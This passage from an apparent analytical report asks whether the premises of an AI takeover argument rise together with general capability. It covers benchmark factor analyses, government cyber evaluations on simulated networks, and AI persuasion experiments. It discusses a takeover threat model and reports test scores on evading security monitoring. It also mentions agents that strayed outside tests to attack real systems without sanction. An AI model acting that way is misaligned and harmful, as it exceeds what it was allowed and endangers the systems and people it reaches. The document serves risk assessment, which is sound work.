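Once the definition has made the three premises certain, the argument depends on whether anyone will build such a system. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, is growing about tenfold a year. Another decade at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. Capability would grow just as much if it rose in proportion to computing power, but it would advance by only ten steps if each step needed ten times as much computing power as the last. Genewein and colleagues think actual progress could fall anywhere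 between these cases.

AI that helps to build better AI could speed up the growth in capability. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) studies the mathematics of such feedback loops. In some models, capability becomes infinite at a definite date, but Ord is not sure that anyone in the field thinks this will happen. He expects something to stop the process first. Capability might then level off, perhaps many orders of magnitude above where it started.

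Ord also points out that several recent models describe growth in AI efficiency, meaning how much work AI can do with a given amount of computing power. They predict an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in the intelligence of each worker. He regards this as something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But an explosion of labour alone might produce Denain and Ho's billion experts without producing anything that was superintelligent by definition. How much those experts could do would again depend on how hard the tasks were.

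## Whether AI abilities rise and fall together in benchmark data

This report has so far assumed a shared capability level, θ. The evidence for it comes mainly from benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to score AI models. If one general ability explained most of what models can do, a model that did well on one benchmark would usually do well on the others. Researchers do find this, partly because newer and larger models are better at almost everything.

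### How factor analysis finds a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability was the cause. The method of factor analysis grew out of this idea.

Suppose each student's score in algebra, physics and essay writing combines general ability with something specific to that test. A test's loading is the correlation between its scores and general ability. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. With loadings of 0.9 for algebra, 0.8 for physics and 0.7 for essays, the correlations are 0.72 between algebra and physics, 0.63 between algebra and essays, and 0.56 between physics and essays.

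Researchers observe only the correlations and calculate the loadings from them. Multiplying algebra's two correlations and dividing by the remaining one gives the square of algebra's loading, 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so the loading is 0.9. Three positively correlated tests will usually fit a single factor. Twelve tests have 66 correlations and only 12 loadings, so a single factor can easily fail to fit, in which case researchers try adding more factors. The requirement that the specific parts be unrelated is the same conditional independence assumption as before, with general ability in place of θ.

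Many AI studies use a close relative called principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. This sum is the first component. If every pair of k tests has correlation r, its share of the variation is

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

If twelve tests all correlated with one another at 0.79, the first component would explain 81 percent of the variance in scores. With four unrelated tests, it would still explain 25 percent, and more in a small sample, where some correlations arise by chance. Researchers therefore compare their results with random data of the same size and keep only the components that are larger than chance would normally produce.

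### The general factor in recent AI models

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a leaderboard covering 421 model configurations and twelve benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one reasoning setting. The main results come from the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. The first component accounted for 79 percent of the variation, and a comparison with random data supported only one factor.

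Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks that use software tools. Zhu checked whether these four formed a factor separate from the academic tests, and under the rule fixed in advance they did not. They correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with each other.

Zhu also tried to predict each of these four benchmarks from the other eleven. A model's average score on the eleven accounted for 77 percent of the variation in the benchmark left out, and three factors accounted for 81 percent. The improvement was small, but on three of the four benchmarks it was unlikely to be due to chance. It disappeared when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, although those methods fitted the data worse. So a single number accounts for most of the differences between models, but two models with the same general level can still differ in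 ways that carry over from one test to another. Some of the differences that the shared-capability model treats as unrelated luck may therefore be related across tests.

Other studies find a general factor of similar size. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, report a factor that accounts for 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Their scores come from the same leaderboard operator as Zhu's, so the two results are not fully independent. *AGC-Bench* (2026) finds a factor that accounts for 81.5 percent of the variation in creativity scores across six domains and 83 models. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 among twelve tests across 591 models.

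These shares are larger than those for people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) puts the usual first component in human tests at 40 to 60 percent. This seems to support Grunewald's view that abilities are more closely linked in AI than in humans, but the AI studies mix old, small models with new, large ones, which could itself produce strong correlations. Similarly, a study of children aged five to fifteen would find a strong correlation between vocabulary and running speed because older children are better at both, even though neither ability improves the other.

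### Adjusting for size and release date

One way to deal with this is to remove the effect of model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of multiple-choice puzzles, such as spotting sarcasm or tracking objects as people swap them. For each set, he fitted a curve that predicted a model's score from its number of parameters, the adjustable values inside it. He then correlated the differences between actual and predicted scores across the sets. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs of sets became slightly negatively correlated.

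Kearns concludes that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. One factor had accounted for 72 percent of the shared variation, but when he included size in his statistical model and allowed scores to follow an S-shaped curve, he found three factors, with 41, 36 and 14 percent. The S-shaped curve without size gave almost the same split, so the curve seems to have caused it. The fall in correlation from 0.64 to 0.48 is better evidence for his conclusion, though size does not explain the substantial correlation that remains.

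Even if model size fully explained why abilities rise and fall together, defenders of catastrophe arguments could still have a shared cause, with size taking the place of θ. If larger models are better at both hacking and persuasion, and nobody knows how large the models of 2035 will be, the premises about them depend on each other.

The factors that Kearns found also began to rise at different model sizes. Small models improved first at simple tasks like counting objects, while only the largest could follow many steps in order. Similarly, in the earlier example, persuasion became easier at a lower capability level than robotics.

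Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard on six benchmarks, and separated each model's general ability from its skill at particular benchmarks. General ability rose reliably with model size. Skill at following instructions, beyond what general ability would predict, did not rise reliably with size and depended almost entirely on how developers had tuned the model after its main training. Some of the tuning that improved this skill was associated with worse scores on a test of loosely structured reasoning. This may be an example of abilities competing with each other, which the shared-capability model leaves out.

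Their results also bear on whether skills stay closely linked near the top of each field, which the exchange under *The bullseye framework* left open. Ranking models by general ability instead of average score left the overall order much the same, but only one model from the original top 1 percent stayed in that group. The persuasion, hacking and robotics premises concern the most capable system, and rankings are least reliable at the top.

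Companies rarely publish the size of their best models now, so Zhu used release dates instead. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. After the time trend was removed from every benchmark, the first factor explained 59.6 percent of the shared variation, down from 74.5 percent. With so few models, the size of this fall is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with no fall. In a smaller sample of 19 models and five benchmarks, Krakauer found that removing the time trend reduced the first component's share from 90 to 77 percent. All ten pairs of benchmarks remained positively correlated, with an average of 0.71, so a model that scored above the trend for its release date on one benchmark usually did so on the others.

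### Signs that newer models specialise

Krakauer also divided the models by period and repeated the analysis within each one, using four benchmarks of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
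| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Krakauer suggests that developers had been following the same approach of training larger models on more data, and then began to specialise.

Four models are far too few to establish this. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models to remove any real connection between the benchmarks, the first component still reached 64 percent about one time in twenty. With four models it would do so more often, so the figure for the last period is compatible with either a strong general factor or none. A more informative analysis, which added a science benchmark, showed the first component falling from 92 to 77 percent between the second and third periods, with seven models in each. In both periods the general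 factor was clearly stronger than chance. Part of the fall might come from the tests, because scores bunch together as models approach full marks, which makes it harder to tell which model is better.

After Krakauer subtracted the general factor from the scores, seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks were negative. He interprets this as a trade-off between abilities, and so as further evidence of specialisation. But subtracting a general factor produces negative correlations automatically, just as a student who is above her own average in some subjects must be below it in others. With five equally correlated tests, the remaining correlations would average −0.25, and Krakauer's averaged −0.24. Advanced science and competition mathematics still stayed positively correlated, as did school arithmetic and programming, so there may be two smaller groups of skills beneath the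 general factor.

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a different second dimension in a larger collection of benchmarks. The first dimension accounts for about half of the variation in scores. Models score high on the second if they are good at long computer tasks but weaker at interpreting video and at advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI named this dimension "Claudiness" and thinks it reflects what Anthropic chose to work on. It accounts for only slightly more variation than chance would produce.

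### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The nearest thing to a published measure of θ is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one number for each model. It uses the following equation for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Statistical software fits C, D and α to all the known scores together. Epoch AI sets the capability scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

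The equation is closely related to the response curves in the shared-capability model, but it predicts a score instead of the probability that a premise is true. It also assumes a single scale from the start. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, gives simplicity as the main reason for this choice. The index's existence is therefore not evidence that AI has only one underlying ability, although the index fits most benchmarks well.

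*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ and argues that it can roughly rank models but cannot measure the distances between them. A different S-shaped curve might fit the scores just as well and give different distances. This is a problem for using the index to judge whether progress is speeding up. But it does not affect the result that two rising response curves never have a negative covariance, because that result depends only on the order of capability levels.

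The essay also points out that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, which could make the general factor look stronger than it is. If the best models did no better than the worst on a task, it probably wouldn't become a popular benchmark, even if it measured a real ability.

### One deep ability, or many that developers raise together

Epoch AI gives two explanations for the general factor. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs a model's performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can raise only that ability, and doing so makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Developers pay to improve all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things.

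Benchmark scores look much the same whether or not a general ability exists. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made a similar objection to Spearman in 1916. If there are a hundred small, unrelated skills and each test draws on fifty of them at random, two tests will share about twenty-five, which gives them a correlation of about 0.5. Factor analysis would then find a general factor even though there is no general ability. Krakauer notes that models could likewise have correlated scores just because they were trained on much the same internet text.

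In the deep world, a skill that nobody trains still improves as developers raise the underlying ability, while in the contingent world it stays roughly where it was.

In the two-level example, suppose developers train AIs to hack but nobody trains them in some other skill that a takeover would need. If the deep explanation is right, the joint probability is still 0.199. If the contingent explanation is right, the premise about the untrained skill has probability 0.1 even when capability is high. The joint probability is then 0.31 × 0.1 = 0.031, and the critic is right to multiply the premises' probabilities. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely would put the joint probability at 0.115.

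Premises about skills that developers pay for can still share a cause in the contingent world, because the same investment funds all of those skills. If the money ran out, progress in programming and in customer service would slow together. Grunewald's prediction that people will want AI able to run a multinational corporation similarly gives a reason to expect many of the skills needed for a takeover to improve together, even if they have nothing in common inside the model. The flaws that titotal expects developers to leave in place are also more likely in the contingent world.

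The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo was better than any human at the board game Go and could do nothing else. A few years later, language models trained only to predict the next word on web pages began to beat systems built for particular language tasks. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Developers' heavy spending on training material for particular industries may be stronger evidence, though this training may also improve other skills.

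Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that models have not seen in training and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for it.

Haznitrama and colleagues ran something close to this test. They adapted three psychological tests for AI, which involve reasoning about abstract patterns, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and working out a sorting rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the overall score on these tests had a correlation of 0.86 with the average of eleven ordinary benchmarks, as the deep explanation predicts. But the picture version of the pattern test had a correlation of only 0.09 with that average. With so few models, this low correlation could easily be due to chance, or skill with pictures may develop separately from most of what ordinary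 benchmarks measure.

A low score on an unusual task doesn't show which world we are in either. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models struggle on a benchmark that requires them to learn a complex board game from experience. In the deep world, the models that scored highest on the index would still struggle least, and the best scores would rise with general capability. In the contingent world, models might not improve until someone trained them to learn this way.

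### Why a correlation of 0.79 cannot go into the formula

For three premises with even odds, the one-factor normal model gives a joint probability of 0.125 if they are independent and 0.34 if every correlation is 0.79. The 0.79 comes from Zhu's study, where it describes how scores vary together across existing AI models. Zhu's study doesn't justify using the 0.34 figure, because the correlation in the formula should be between the things people don't know about a future system.

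Suppose hacking and persuasion scores each rise by exactly ten points a year, apart from unrelated random errors of typically about five points. Comparing one model from each of seven years would show a correlation of about 0.94, nearly all of it due to the trend. But a forecaster who knew the trend would be uncertain only about the errors, and since these are unrelated, the two premises about 2035 would be independent.

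Real forecasters don't know whether the trend will continue. If progress in both abilities might speed up or slow down together, the premises become dependent again. To estimate how strongly, it would help to know whether persuasion has also improved quickly during periods when hacking improved unusually fast. Removing the time trend, as Krakauer did, comes closer to answering this than a raw correlation does, but it still compares models rather than time periods.

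The correlation between two skills across models can also be lower than the correlation between the premises about them. If ten companies released equally advanced models in the same month, some better at hacking and others at persuasion, the two skills would be negatively correlated across those models. Both premises could still depend heavily on whether computing power keeps growing until 2035, which would make them likely to be true or false together.

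The correlation in the formula also depends on how uncertain the thresholds are. Testing more models would not show how hard it is to win over a ministry's staff, for example.

Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* compares 15 benchmarks and reports a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The small gap suggests that skill carries over between subjects. But the correlations also depend on which models are included. Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, and Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years tend to show higher correlations. One benchmark includes models from 2019 to 2025, which almost any test would rank in a similar order. Another includes only models released since December 2024, whose rankings could differ more from test to test.

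### Persuasion and robotics in the benchmarks

The benchmarks in these studies cover a narrower range of abilities than the three premises do. Zhu's twelve benchmarks include academic knowledge, scientific programming, finding information in long documents, following instructions and professional tasks on a computer. Kearns used multiple-choice puzzles, and Krakauer's main analyses used benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. Hacking is the best represented of the three abilities, since much of it is programming, and Epoch AI publishes a separate index for it. Almost none of the benchmarks test the ability to change a person's mind, and none test the ability to control a robot.

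The sample of models is also narrow. The Epoch Capabilities Index leaves out any model with fewer than four benchmark scores, which would exclude a system that only controls a robot. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is very capable in its own field. A sample made up mostly of general-purpose language models is likely to show a stronger general factor than one that included chess programs, warehouse robots and self-driving cars.

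A statistical factor can describe only the tests used to calculate it. A school that tested its pupils in algebra, physics and essay writing might find a strong general factor, but the results would not show which pupils could swim.

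## How closely hacking follows general capability

Of the three premises, hacking has the best evidence for a link to general capability, partly because it relies so heavily on programming. A computer can also check whether an attack worked, so researchers can repeat a test many times without anyone judging the results.

### Two companies' models in the same month

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests new models on simulated company networks. Taking over one of these networks, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish. It succeeded in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average,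 compared with 16 for the next best model.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks and finished in two of ten attempts. On the institute's expert-level tasks, which test single skills, its average success rate was 71.4 percent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Mythos Preview had 68.6 percent and GPT-5.4 had 52.4 percent. The institute said that if hacking skill is a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, further increases could follow quickly.

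The institute was right to say "if", because two companies would reach similar levels of hacking ability at about the same time whether that ability came with general capability or both companies had decided to train for it.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic says it did not explicitly train the model to have these skills, and that they emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic knows what it trained the model on, so this is more direct evidence than the timing. But a company can train a model in security without intending to, because any large collection of code and coding exercises will include some security material.

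The two models were also less evenly matched than they first appeared. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some of the comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5, and that the version Anthropic gave to its partners was much stronger. When the institute tested a newer version, it finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. It also finished a second network, Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had finished.

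### Hacking and software trends

The AI Security Institute also estimates the length of hacking task that a model can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to its report *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The length would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second.

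Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend. The institute can't tell by how much, because the models succeeded at nearly all of its longest tasks. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

METR, a research non-profit, makes similar estimates for software engineering in general, and the institute calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results. But two unrelated skills could improve at the same speed by chance, so a more informative test is whether hacking and general ability rise above their trends at the same time.

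Hacking and general capability rose together in April 2026. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi writes that results on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index followed a very clear trend line until Mythos Preview rose above it. The blogger attributes this to Mythos Preview being larger than Anthropic's earlier models as well as newer, which would make size the shared cause of both gains. The evidence from software tasks is weaker, since including Mythos Preview in METR's data shortens the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.

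Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a separate index and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The index compares Mythos Preview only with earlier hacking results, so the model's lead could reflect a general jump in capability rather than one specific to hacking. If the model was also 7 months ahead in everything else, hacking gained nothing extra, but if it was only 2 months ahead in everything else, hacking gained 5 months beyond general capability. These cases are hard to tell apart when the interval runs from 3 to 13 months.

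### Finding flaws, exploiting them and avoiding detection

An attacker has to find a software flaw and then work out how to exploit it. Mythos Preview was a clear advance in the second step. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports 157 successes for Mythos Preview and 15 for Opus 4.6 on a separate benchmark of 898 known flaws.

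It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations, and the total was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered companies up to $100 million of free use to check their software, and with that much spending earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, which had already been heavily checked, including by other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

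All of this is consistent with the shared-capability model. Finding flaws may become easy at a lower capability level than exploiting them does, just as persuasion had a lower threshold than robotics in the earlier example.

A result from autumn 2026 fits the model less well. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware with no planted flaws, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. On long attack scenarios, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59 percent of the time on average, compared with 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on those scenarios at the end of 2025, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. But on tasks that tested evading security monitoring, the two models scored almost the same,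 with 52 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The newer model is much better than the older one at breaking in, but seems no better at going unnoticed. The evasion tasks belong to a set of only 22, so chance could have hidden a modest improvement. If the result holds up, it counts against treating hacking as a single skill with a single response curve, because the hacking premise requires an AI to keep control of a network as well as enter it.

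### Moonshot's removal of hacking material

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Fortune (2026) described it as comparable to Anthropic's Fable, but it was much weaker at hacking. British and American government testers found that it completed 17 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In tests on 41 known flaws in a browser component, the American models gained full control of the program about 20 times and Kimi K3 never did, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

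Kimi K3 therefore looks like a model with high general capability and mediocre hacking skill. But its general scores may have overstated its capability. The Decoder links the hacking results to an accusation by the US science adviser Michael Kratsios that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on Fable's best outputs. A model trained to imitate a stronger one could do well on the kinds of tasks it copied and worse on others. In that case, the hacking tests would be a better guide to its general capability than the general tests.

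In October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is Kimi K3 with much more training. Moonshot had noticed that the model's hacking skill rose steadily during this training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks among the model's practice exercises. The company removed both from the public version's training and kept the ordinary coding tasks. For comparison, it also had a version trained with both left in.

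The test was Moonshot's own. It gave a model the source code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, a short hint and three attempts to exploit it. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking material removed | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking material kept | 90.5% |

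This comparison is the closest thing to an experiment on whether hacking follows general capability. The model gained 57 points with the hacking material and 48 without it, or about five sixths as much. That fraction slightly overstates the effect of the general training, because scores bunch together near 100 percent. On a log-odds scale, the model made nearly three quarters of the gain without the hacking material.

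If AI skills were entirely separate and each needed its own training, removing the hacking material should have left the score near 33 percent. Epoch AI's "deep" explanation predicts the large gain. But the removal also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. A developer can therefore change how well a model hacks by choosing its training material, so two systems with the same general capability could differ in hacking ability.

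There are three reasons to be cautious about the five sixths. Kimi K3.1 Pro started from Kimi K3, so removing material from the later training would not erase what Kimi K3 had already learned about security. Ordinary coding exercises also teach some of the same skills, since fixing a bug requires finding it first. Finally, to be sure that the removal affected hacking in particular, we would need to know that the two versions were equally good at everything else.

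The size of the gain is also odd. The hacking score more than doubled, but Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the score on the company's own test of long coding projects rose only from 55.95 to 61.2 percent. The hacking test may be more sensitive because it has many tasks that Kimi K3 had narrowly failed. Or the extra training may have improved something that hacking depends on more than ordinary coding does, such as persistence after failed attempts.

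Even a perfect version of the experiment would leave most of the defenders' case untested, because hacking and programming are closely related skills. Moonshot's result is evidence that training in programming carries over to hacking, but not that it would help an AI win over a ministry's staff or repair a power station.

### From test networks to the systems a takeover would need

The Last Ones is much easier to take over than the networks in the hacking premise, which have the best security teams and tools of 2026. The attacker starts inside the network, the designers have left a route through it, nobody is defending it, and the attacker isn't penalized for setting off alarms.

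Zero Energy, the hardest of the networks the institute has built since, has stronger security and no planted attack route. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. This is about as close to a hard threshold as a single test can show. Success on Zero Energy is also informative about capability, unlike success in the imagined break-in at a town council, which even a weak system would probably have managed.

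Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 attempts, and that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Thesis9 cautions that no security team was watching the network and that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the model's safeguards against hacking. That makes the result a weaker guide to what members of the public could do with the model, but the premise concerns what the system itself can do.

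Experts disagree about how the newest models would fare against better-protected systems. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level. A model can reach this level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. Irregular, which tested the same model, found that it could not successfully attack fully hardened targets and that it solved none of the challenges in the most difficult group.

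Both could be right if Irregular sets a higher standard for "fully hardened" than OpenAI does for "hardened". Exploiting one program also doesn't necessarily get an attacker into the organisation that runs it. In one of Irregular's cases, GPT-6 Astra took control of part of a common browser, but the testers had turned off a protective layer that a real attacker would also have had to break through.

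*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calls simulated networks the best public proxy for this kind of ability, but not a direct estimate of success in real attacks. Agents have strayed outside their tests and attacked real systems, as the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) notes, but those systems were not necessarily well defended.

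An AI attempting a takeover would also have less choice of target than a thief. A thief who fails to break into one bank can try another, so a model that solves 86 of 226 challenges would be very successful at theft. But an AI that needs a particular army's communications must break into those. If a takeover required breaking into ten particular networks, and the AI had an independent 0.9 chance of breaking into each, it would get into all ten with probability 0.35. The true figure would probably be higher, because many organisations run the same software and one flaw could open several networks.

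The AI would then have to stay in all of them while people who knew it was there tried to remove it. Those people could disconnect machines, replace them or shut down the whole network. No one was there to do any of that during GPT-6.2 Astra's five hours in Zero Energy.

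## How closely persuasion follows general capability

Unlike tests of hacking, experiments on persuasion need human participants, often thousands. The experiments so far suggest that more capable models are somewhat more persuasive, but persuasiveness seems to follow capability less closely than hacking skill does. Most of the evidence concerns political opinions, which people can change without giving anything up.

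### What "easy persuasion" can mean

The claim that AI will find persuasion easy could mean that it will shift average opinion slightly, manipulate a few chosen people, or convince almost anyone of almost anything. A shift of two percentage points in average opinion can decide a close election. Recruiting a discontented engineer at a data centre takes far more influence, but only over that engineer.

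The persuasion premise requires the system to persuade most of the trained staff it picks, not just a few. That is much closer to convincing almost anyone than to shifting average opinion, which most experiments measure.

### Size, training and instructions in the Levers experiments

The largest set of experiments comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to one of 19 language models, which argued for one side of one of 707 political issues. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Before and after, participants answered three questions rating their agreement from 0 to 100. The researchers measured the effect by comparing the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. An effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by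 10, or that one person in ten moved from 0 to 100 and the rest didn't move.

Persuasion rose by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model, with a 95 percent interval of 1.07 to 2.13. The slope was 1.83 among models that the researchers gave identical chat training. Among models that companies had tuned in their own ways, it was 0.32, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so the researchers could infer little from size about which of these would be more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people's views by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both thought to be much larger, moved them by 10.5 and 9.1.

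Several other changes mattered as much as size or more:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.6 |
| A hundred times the training compute | 3.2 |
| OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | 3.5 |
| Choosing replies with a persuasion model, open models | 2.3 |
| The same, company-tuned models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
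| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

The persuasion model was a version of GPT-4o trained on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind most. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least twelve replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This method made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

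Most of these gains came with more information. When told to use facts, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise, but the share that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. The AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker material.

Two smaller studies also found that training can make a model more persuasive without making it larger. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, trained a small model on persuasive arguments, after which its texts changed opinions by 0.3 standard deviations more than before. Texts by the much larger GPT-4 did no better than neutral ones. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used trial and error to train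 an even smaller model to persuade almost as well as large ones, but its listeners were other language models.

### A gentle slope and a separate input

These results weaken the shared-cause argument for persuasion without refuting it. Persuasion rises with model size, so we should expect some positive dependence between the persuasion and hacking premises. But Genewein and colleagues' growth rate for effective computing power would give ten tenfold increases over a decade, and if the linear trend continued, these would raise the average effect by only about 16 points, from around 10 to around 26. If winning over a ministry's staff needs far more influence than that, the premise's response curve is almost flat over the levels AI might reach by 2035.

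In the two-level example, the persuasion premise could instead have probability 0.45 if capability is high and 0.25 if it is low, rather than 0.8 and 0.1. Its marginal probability would still be 0.31, but the probability that persuasion and hacking are both easy would fall from 0.199 to 0.126, not far above the critic's 0.096.

As with hacking, skill at persuasion depends on the developer's choice of training as well as on general capability. If that choice is unrelated to capability, it makes the persuasion premise more or less likely without linking it to the hacking premise, unless the same investment funds training in both skills.

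A good objection is that the experiments measured model size rather than general ability, which is what θ stands for. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o may have made it better at many things besides persuasion. If so, some of the gain credited to training should be credited to general capability, and persuasion follows θ more closely than it follows size.

### Whether the slope has changed in newer models

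*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a report on tests at Shanghai AI Lab, supports that objection. It describes a strong positive correlation between a model's general capability and its success at persuasion across nine controversial topics, with advanced reasoning models well ahead.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) reached a similar conclusion from two experiments with 19,145 people. In August 2025, four models arguing about immigration raised the share of people who agreed with them by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. An earlier study with an older model had found no clear difference between AI and campaign advertisements. In November, Chen, Kalla and Le tested newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and retested xAI's Grok 4.

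Grok 4 took part in both experiments, so it can serve as a rough baseline. On each of the two issues, the three newer models beat it by about 3 points more, on average, than their predecessors had. This is weak evidence of progress, because the difference is small enough to be chance and the task was different in the second experiment, where the models always argued against the participant's own view.

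Grok 4 fits the shared-capability model badly. Its developer had reported that it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a hard test of expert knowledge, yet it was the least persuasive model overall in both experiments. The ranking also changed with the instructions. GPT-5 was more persuasive than Claude Sonnet 4.5 when they were simply asked to persuade, but telling them to rely on information cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11 and made Claude more persuasive.

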